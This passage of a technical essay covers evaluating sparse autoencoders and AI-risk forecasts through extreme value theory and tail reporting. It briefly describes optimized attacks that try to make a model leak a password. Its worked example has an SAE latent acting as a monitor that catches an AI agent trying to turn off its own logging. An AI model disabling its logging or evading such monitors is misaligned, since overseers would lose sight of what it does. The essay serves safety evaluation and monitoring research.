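or $u + \sigma\ln(N\zeta)$ when $\xi$ is zero. For one in a million, $N\zeta$ is $10^6 \times 0.01 = 10{,}000$. At $\xi = 0.3$, $10{,}000^{0.3}$ is 15.85, so the return level is $1 + (0.5/0.3) \times 14.85$, or about 25.7. The next table keeps the threshold and scale fixed and changes only the tail index.

| Frequency of the error | $\xi = 0$ | $\xi = 0.3$ | $\xi = 0.5$ |
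|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| One in a million | 5.6 | 25.7 | 100 |
| One in a billion | 9.1 | 209 | 3,162 |

The three tails look similar at one token in 1,000, where a sample of this size has about 100 examples. At one in a million they differ by a factor of 18, and at one in a billion by a factor of almost 350. Raising the tail index from just 0.3 to 0.4 nearly doubles the one-in-a-million error, from 25.7 to 49.5.

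A standard approximation, which also allows for error in the scale, gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 40 for the return level of 25.7. With 10,000 tokens and 100 exceedances, the interval would be about 6 to 107, too wide to distinguish a mild tail from a disastrous one. Both intervals allow only for sampling noise, and are valid only if the Pareto formula still holds for errors ten times rarer than the larger sample can show and a hundred times rarer than the smaller one can.

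Errors exceed the return level once per million tokens on average, so the chance of at least one exceedance in a million independent tokens is 63%. The same fit gives the mean error among the worst one in a million tokens, which is 6.1, 37 or 200 for the three tail indices. This mean is infinite if $\xi$ is 1 or more.

The evaluator should state which error the tail index describes. Squaring an error doubles its tail index, so the same SAE could have an index of 0.15 for the length of the error vector and 0.3 for the squared error.

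An evaluator may not need extrapolation for plain reconstruction error, because a sample of 100 million tokens should contain about 100 one-in-a-million errors. Extrapolation is more useful for scores that take much longer to compute, such as the effect of each reconstruction on the model's later predictions. Reconstruction error is still good for testing the method, because the evaluator can fit the tail on 100,000 tokens, forecast the size of the one-in-a-million error, and compare the forecast with the larger sample.

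### How a tail index can come out wrong

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence that a tail fit can easily mislead. Zhou tested whether the tail index distinguishes language models that have the same mean toxicity, both overall and over the worst tenth of outputs. Four models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier gave every completion a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Zhou fixed the sample size, the tests and the smallest difference worth reporting before the main runs.

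In a pilot with only 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. The threshold was the 95th percentile, so each estimate used 100 exceedances, and the difference of 0.28 was barely more than one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The goodness-of-fit test had passed every time in the pilot because it checks whether the Pareto formula suits the data, not whether there are enough data to estimate its parameters.

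Zhou calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between two tail indices near zero requires at least 1,570 exceedances for each model. By the same formula, indices near 0.3 would require about 2,650. Few evaluations of interpretability tools are large enough to support a claim that one tool has a heavier tail than another, unless the scores are as easy to compute as reconstruction error.

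In the full runs, the tail indices came out between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails. An index of 1.21 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a toxicity score because it cannot exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test also rejected the formula for three of the four models. Zhou then converted each score $s$ to $\log(s/(1-s))$, which has no upper limit. The new tail indices lay between −0.18 and 0, and the formula passed the test for all four models.

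The conversion was probably the right remedy, but Zhou also raised the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile, so the comparison doesn't isolate the conversion's effect. The higher threshold left about 300 exceedances per model, below the study's own minimum of 500, and the test may have passed partly because it had less data. Either way, no pair of models met the conditions for a claim about tail shape. The warning applies to interpretability because detection scores, sensitivity and probing accuracy all have upper limits.

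### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

The best evidence that extrapolation can work comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to predict from a small test how a language model would behave once users had sent it far more queries. Each query has some probability $p$ of producing the unwanted behavior, and this probability varies between queries even when no failure occurs. A test can therefore provide something to extrapolate from even if every answer in it is free of the behavior.

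The method converts each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score can take any value, so a forecast can never turn into a probability above 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, for high scores,

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

and fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Since $a$ is negative, the score that one query in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and reversing the conversion gives the probability.

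Suppose a line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.0001 of producing the behavior, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. Each tenfold increase in rarity then halves $-\log p$, so the forecast is a probability of at least 0.1 for one query in 10,000 and at least 0.32 for one in 100,000. No query in the test produced the behavior more than about 1% of the time, but a deployment of 100,000 queries should include one that produces it about a third of the time.

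A straight line here corresponds to the Pareto formula with $\xi$ fixed at zero, which is why the method can work with only ten values. If $\xi$ were fitted freely to ten exceedances, its standard error would be over 0.3 and the forecast would be nearly worthless. Fixing $\xi$ avoids that noise but assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the converted scores have an exponential tail.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, equivalent to a log-normal distribution for $-\log p$. This extrapolates from typical queries rather than the worst ones. Average errors are reported in orders of magnitude.

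| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| How often that forecast was too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline underestimated more than twice as often, and underestimates are the dangerous error in a safety test. The line's forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000.

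The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude seems high given the 72%. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000, so some forecasts were badly wrong. Some of these misses would make little practical difference, because many of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

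The method also worked on a less adversarial task, in which models with various system prompts chose between a safe and a misaligned action. Its average error in the highest probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were closer, 0.14 against 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned action more likely than the safe one. When the researchers averaged over several questions, the two methods did about equally well.

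Jones and colleagues list several limits. The forecast uses only ten values, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. The method gives no uncertainty estimate, and the experiments did not test what happens when the kind of query changes. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would cost too much. Angell and colleagues have since reported that applying extreme value theory to their importance sampling estimates for individual queries can predict the worst case on unseen queries.

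To apply this method to an interpretability tool, an evaluator needs a score that varies even when nothing fails. For a monitor, this score could be how far each dangerous conversation's score lies above the alarm threshold. If the tool only gives yes or no answers, the evaluator has to use failure rates instead.

### Training a model to have a more predictable tail

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

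They divide the forecast error into parts with different causes. One is noise from ranking. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on average, on a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.8 times rarer than that. The tenth highest is almost exactly where the method puts it, so the line tilts and the forecast is slightly too high on average. Another part arises when the true tail bends away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous part arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test happens to lack. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, and the forecast is too low.

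No method using only ordinary inputs can correct for a rare kind of input that behaves differently, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

Their first experiment used a language model instructed never to reveal a password. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would contain no such attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain about three on average. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it by less than a factor of 6.

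In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid that sometimes contained traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward did about as well, with a factor of 15. Adding a correction to the forecast raised the factor to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

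Training a model to be more predictable can make it less safe. When the researchers trained without a safeguard and always used the same split, the forecast improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. In an early run on the toxic prompts, the model's replies also collapsed. A developer could try to train an SAE this way, with reconstruction error as the risk score, but would need to check that the SAE's other scores had not worsened.

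### When extrapolation fails

The forecasts that were too low for all eleven models show how a tail fit can fail when the data mix different types of failure. Suppose the exceedances in the SAE example had an exponential tail with a scale of 0.5, which would make the one-in-a-million error 5.6. Now suppose that one token in 500,000 belongs to a rare kind with an error of about 50. A sample of 100,000 tokens will contain none of them 82% of the time, and the fit will then look fine but put the one-in-a-million error near 5.6, when it is actually about 50.

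Slicing by norm and position before fitting helps, because tokens with massive activations can then have a fit of their own. Delisle and Tan offer another way to separate errors. If $v$ is the direction in which activations vary most, scaled to length 1, the squared error $\lVert e \rVert^2$ on any token splits exactly into two parts:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = (v \cdot e)^2 + \lVert e - (v \cdot e)\,v \rVert^2$$

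The first part is the error along the dominant direction, and the second is the remaining error. Their tails can be very different, so a single fit to the total might not describe either one. Delisle and Tan use the split for averages, so fitting a separate tail to each part would be new.

A threshold that is too low causes a similar problem even when the sample contains the rare kind of error. Suppose 98% of the errors above 1.0 come from ordinary tokens and exceed the threshold by 0.3 on average, while the other 2% come from a second kind of token and exceed it by 3 on average, with exponential tails for both. An evaluator who fits a single exponential tail to all of them gets a scale of 0.354 and estimates the one-in-a-million error at 4.3. The true figure is 16.9, because almost all errors that large come from the second kind. Raising the threshold to 4.0 would isolate the second kind,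 but only about seven tokens in 100,000 exceed 4.0. Letting the tail index vary would reduce the underestimate but not eliminate it, since the mixture does not follow the Pareto formula at the lower threshold.

Dependence mostly affects the uncertainty. If the 1,000 exceedances came from 50 documents with 20 each, they might carry little more information than 50 independent ones. The standard error of the tail index would then be about 0.18 rather than 0.04, and the interval would run from slightly below zero to about 0.66. Resampling whole documents and refitting each time works here too. Another option is to keep only the largest error in each document, although this gives a rate per document rather than per token.

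A change in the inputs can ruin an extrapolation while barely affecting the average. If a new kind of text makes up 0.1% of tokens in use and the SAE has an error of 50 on it, the other 99.9% of the data are unchanged, but the one-in-10,000 error is now about 50. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have tails that are arbitrarily far apart. In the password experiment, drawing the test only from the mildest prompts raised the original model's squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

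Some failures have no milder form from which a tail fit could extrapolate. For example, a dictionary either has a latent for a concept or lacks one, and the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacks latents for some London boroughs. Good results on the concepts a dictionary covers are little evidence about the rest, so a tail fit can't replace checking against a list of required concepts.

### The CLEVER score

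An earlier attempt to apply extreme value theory to neural networks shows that a good fit can still give a wrong answer. Attackers can often make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate the smallest change that could cause a wrong label, without relying on any particular attack.

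Let $g(x)$ be the gap between the classifier's output for the correct label and its output for the attacker's label. The attack succeeds when the gap reaches zero. If the gap cannot shrink faster than a rate $L$ anywhere near the original image $x_0$, no change smaller than

$$\frac{g(x_0)}{L}$$

can succeed. This is a real guarantee if $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the region. But an image can have 150,000 numbers, and nobody can check every point around it.

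Weng and colleagues therefore estimated $L$ from block maxima. For each image, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, measured the slope at every point, and kept the steepest slope in each batch. To these maxima they fitted the distribution from the first theorem with a negative tail index, which has an upper limit, and used that limit as $L$. The resulting score is called CLEVER.

The formula passed a goodness-of-fit test on nearly all the images. Even so, a known attack succeeded with a smaller change than the score on up to 25% of images for the classifier Inception-v3, and on at most 4% for two other classifiers. Weng and colleagues report that the differences were fairly small, but the score was not a lower limit on those images. Random points can easily miss the steepest place in a large space, which is what an attacker searches for.

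Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case in which the CLEVER score fails completely. He rounded each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a vulnerable classifier. The output then changes only in jumps, and the slope between them is exactly zero. Random points almost never land on a jump, so every sampled slope is zero and the score rates the classifier as extremely robust, although the rounding has hardly changed it. CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies that assumption and leaves the problem in place.

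*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) answered that the evaluator can ignore the rounding when calculating slopes, since a rounded image is almost the same as the original. The paper tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. For the label easiest to attack, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with coarse rounding, so the rounding no longer made the classifier look safer than it was.

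The correction works when the evaluator knows about the rounding, and Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Goodfellow had already accepted that such users might get reasonable estimates. He was still concerned that numerical problems inside a network can have the same effect, which would not be visible in the score. An SAE evaluator faces a similar problem when the sample is missing a rare kind of input. Adding more tokens of the kinds already sampled would narrow the interval around the wrong answer, so it is more useful to search for inputs that might not match the fit.

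## Writing and judging a report that shows the tail

Once an evaluator has measured the tail, other people need to be able to see and check it. No published SAE evaluation seems to follow the full format proposed below, although several of its parts appear in existing releases.

### A proposed format

1. The intended use, the kind of text the tool will read, and the failure threshold, all fixed before the test.
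2. The mean of each score. For reconstruction error, also the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the expected shortfall for the worst 0.1% and the maximum.
3. The worst slices, with the number of tokens and documents in each, the same figures for a reference SAE, and the number of slices the evaluator looked at.
4. The number of dead and rarely firing latents, with the window.
5. The main scores for a random baseline and for a second seed.
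6. The worst cases that recurred on fresh data, sorted by severity, and the suspected ones that did not.

### The format filled in for an invented SAE

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes and executes code. The company wants a latent to trigger an alarm when the agent tries to turn off its own logging, so that staff can see what set the alarm off. It is considering SAE A, which has 32,768 latents and differs from the company's current SAE B only in its sparsity penalty.

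The company sets two conditions before the test. In any slice of agent transcripts, at most 1% of tokens may have a normalized error above 1. The best latent must detect at least 80% of attempts to turn off logging, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless transcripts.

The test text is 10 million tokens from 10,000 documents.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.805 | 0.796 |
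| Mean L0 | 80 | 80 |
| Mean explanation score, 1,000 live latents | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Single-latent probing, 35 tasks | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Median error | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 99th percentile | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 11.8 | 0.95 |
| Maximum error | 95 | 1.6 |

SAE A wins or ties on all four averages, and its percentiles also look fine. The problem first appears in the expected shortfall. Its 95% interval, computed by resampling whole documents, is about 10 to 14, so the gap is not due to a few extreme tokens that happened to be sampled. The slices show where the large errors are.

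| Slice | Tokens | Documents | SAE A's mean error | SAE B's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 20,000 | 400 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| Keys and hashes | 10,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Other code | 970,000 | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Everything else | 9,000,000 | 9,800 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Shell commands are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, and an agent would probably use them to turn off logging. SAE A has an error above 1 on 4,000 of the 20,000 shell tokens, and its mean error on those 4,000 is 28. These high-error tokens are one in 2,500 of all tokens, too few to affect the 99.9th percentile. They lower explained variance by about 0.011, and SAE A more than makes up for this with slightly better reconstructions of ordinary text. Keys and hashes are hard for both SAEs, so they are no reason to prefer either one.

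In SAE A, 2,600 latents never fired in the 10 million tokens. Another 3,400 fired only after the first million, so they are rare rather than dead. A second seed of SAE A has a mean error of 5.7 on shell commands, which suggests that the training recipe caused the problem, not one unlucky run. A random baseline with a frozen decoder explains only 0.57 of the variance but scores 0.70 on probing, so SAE A's probing score of 0.74 is weak evidence that it found the right concepts.

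The evaluator then reads the 50 tokens with the largest errors. Most come from commands that chain several programs together. In 100 new documents with shell commands, 19% of the shell tokens have an error above 1, close to the original 20%, so the evaluator adds this failure to the list. Finnish text also had a high mean error at first, 0.41 in six documents. In 300 new Finnish documents the mean is 0.19, so the evaluator lists it separately, as a suspected failure that did not recur.

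Finally, the evaluator tests the best latent in each SAE on 200 transcripts in which an agent tries to turn off logging. All the detectors below have a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | Attempts caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best latent, SAE A | 118 | 59% |
| Best latent, SAE B | 164 | 82% |
| Best latent, random baseline | 30 | 15% |
| Classifier on the raw activations | 176 | 88% |

### How the choice depends on the use

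Judging by the averages alone, the company would have replaced SAE B with SAE A, which fails both conditions. SAE B meets the first condition because only 20 of its shell tokens have an error above 1. It meets the second only narrowly, with a rate of 82% and a 95% interval from 76% to 87%. If the true rate is 82%, raising the lower end of the interval above 80% would take about 1,400 examples. The simple classifier catches more attempts than either SAE, so the company might do best to use the classifier to raise alarms and SAE B to help explain them.

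A researcher looking for themes in customer reviews should instead choose SAE A. It reconstructs ordinary text slightly better, and its failure on shell commands doesn't matter here because reviews contain none.

A team that needs SAE A for some other reason could keep it and send any document with an error above 1 to a second check. If the bad tokens are in 160 documents, the second check would cover only 1.6% of all documents but 40% of those with shell commands, so the team would rely on it for much of its monitoring. To steer with one latent, the team would still need to test that latent.

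### What recent releases publish

SAEBench covers more of the format than a single score would. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining its scores into one number because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. The suite also tracks every latent's firing rate, and its charts include a baseline from principal component analysis, which reconstructs activations perfectly but uses about as many components per token as the activation has entries. But each quality score is still a mean over tokens, latents or tasks.

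In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of SAE quality. They plot the distribution of firing rates over about 51 million tokens and show how explanation scores vary with firing rate. For reconstruction, they report means over about 2.1 million tokens from the same distribution as the training text. They released extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0 in each group of SAEs. They list several open problems, including how to measure what SAEs miss and how much it matters.

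The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven language models, and most of its technical report covers applications such as steering and data classification. The report calls the number of dead latents in almost all the SAEs "negligible" but gives no count or window. The team also removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data but did not state the cutoff.

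Delisle and Tan show how much that filter can change an evaluation. They compared the share of variance that the Qwen-Scope SAEs leave unexplained overall with the share they leave unexplained outside the dominant direction. With all tokens included, the second share was 92 to 220 times the first at the early and middle layers they tested. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm each removed about 0.8% of activations and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. The choice of cutoff hardly mattered, but readers need to know whether the evaluator applied one.

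Other papers report similar averages. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports explained variance and the rise in the model's loss, broken down by layer and component. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) adds a standard deviation over five training seeds, but averages its probing scores over 113 tasks. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) counts a latent as alive if it fires at least once during the evaluation, so a longer evaluation can raise the count but not lower it.

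Chaudhry and colleagues log more of the distribution. For every score they record the mean, the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, along with the minimum and maximum where relevant. This is good practice, but the 90th percentile cannot show a failure on 1% of tokens, let alone SAE A's failure on 0.04%. SAE A's standard deviation would be about 0.6 instead of less than 0.2, which would show that something was wrong but not where. The ranges in their tables are also easy to misread. An entry such as 13.9% dead latents, with a range from 12.8% to 15.3%, summarizes three training runs. The range shows how much the average varies between seeds and does not cover the worst tokens.

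They do give a window of 10,000 training steps for dead latents, which they say is 10 to 50 million tokens. With the batch size they give for Pythia-70M, 10,000 steps would be about 82 million tokens. Stating the window in tokens would avoid the ambiguity.

### Objections to reporting the tail

Tail figures are noisy, but so are many averages. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin used the noise between reruns of each SAEBench test to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that a reader should trust. That difference was 0.016 for explanation scores and 0.035 for single-latent probing. SAE A leads SAE B by 0.01 on both, so neither lead is strong evidence that A is better. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. On several scores, including single-latent probing, a different variant scored best for each seed.

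An average can also measure the wrong thing. Two of the SAEBench scores are based on switching latents off. When the test switched off 500 latents, both scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer.

By comparison, SAE A's error on shell commands is 12 times SAE B's, and the 95% interval for SAE A's error is about 5.3 to 6.7. A large tail effect can be much clearer than a small difference in means if the report gives the interval and the sample size. The objection does hold for the maximum, which is useful for finding a case to read but not for ranking tools.

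A critic could also choose slices that make a tool look bad, including some that do so only by chance, as Finnish text did at first. Evaluators can limit this by choosing the main slices before the test, stating how many others they looked at, and confirming the bad ones on new text. A reference SAE also helps. But a developer who publishes only an average has also chosen a slice, and can make the tool look better by leaving out special tokens or testing on the same kind of text as in training.

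Massive activations can make an SAE worse on other tokens, even though they carry little information about the text and a user might reasonably not care how well the SAE rebuilds them. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back exactly afterwards. In the models where that direction dominated, the new SAEs disrupted the model's predictions up to 44% less and had up to 33.9% less error outside the direction. In GPT-2, about 84% of the reduction in error came from ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan think removing the direction helped by freeing capacity, since on tokens with massive activations a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for features aligned with that direction.

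Massive activations can also mislead researchers about which latents are important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second training run, while 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 latents chosen at random. The two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, did not have this problem.

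So an evaluator should measure the effect of each bad slice instead of assuming it. If substituting reconstructions only on shell tokens gave a KL divergence of 0.41 for SAE A and 0.05 for SAE B, the errors would clearly matter. If both were near zero, the company could worry less about the reconstruction error, although SAE A's best latent would still miss too many attempts.

Reporting percentiles and slices takes almost no extra compute, because they need no model runs beyond those for the basic measures of reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues timed SAEBench on one consumer graphics card, for SAEs with about 16,000 latents. The full suite took about 65 minutes per SAE, including nine for the basic measures, plus 107 minutes of setup that later evaluations can reuse. Second seeds and random baselines take much more compute because each requires another training run, and reading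 cases takes people's time. A developer with many SAEs could train a second seed for one typical configuration, as McDougall and colleagues did, and publish the error on every token so that others can make their own slices.

The most serious objection is that developers will optimize any published tail score. For example, the penalty that McDougall and colleagues used against dense latents makes the firing-rate histogram look cleaner but may make the dictionary less faithful to the model.

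Reconstruction error would be just as easy to game. A developer could make SAE A return the mean activation whenever that was closer than its reconstruction. If the 4,000 bad tokens lie at a typical distance from the mean, their error would fall from 28 to about 1, and so would the expected shortfall. But the latents wouldn't change, and the best one would still catch only 59% of attempts to turn off logging.

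Averages can be gamed too, since SAE training directly optimizes one. A report is harder to game if it includes several kinds of tail measure, at least one of which tests the tool in its intended use. An outside evaluator can also keep some slices private and replace them from time to time.

### Questions for a report that gives only averages

A reviewer can learn a lot from the developer's answers to these questions, even without running the tool.

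- How large a failure could the average hide?
- Which tokens did the evaluator leave out, by what rule, and how does the tool score on them?
- How many separate documents, latents or tasks went into the mean, and how rare a failure could a sample of that size reveal?
- Does the test text resemble what the tool will read in use?
- How many latents are dead, and over how many tokens?
- What would a tool that had learned nothing score on the same test?
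- Is the gap between the two tools larger than the gap between two seeds, or between two runs of the same test?
- Which cases did someone read, and how did that person choose them?
- Did anyone test the specific latents, concepts or prompts that the user will rely on?
- Will the developer share the score for each token and each latent?
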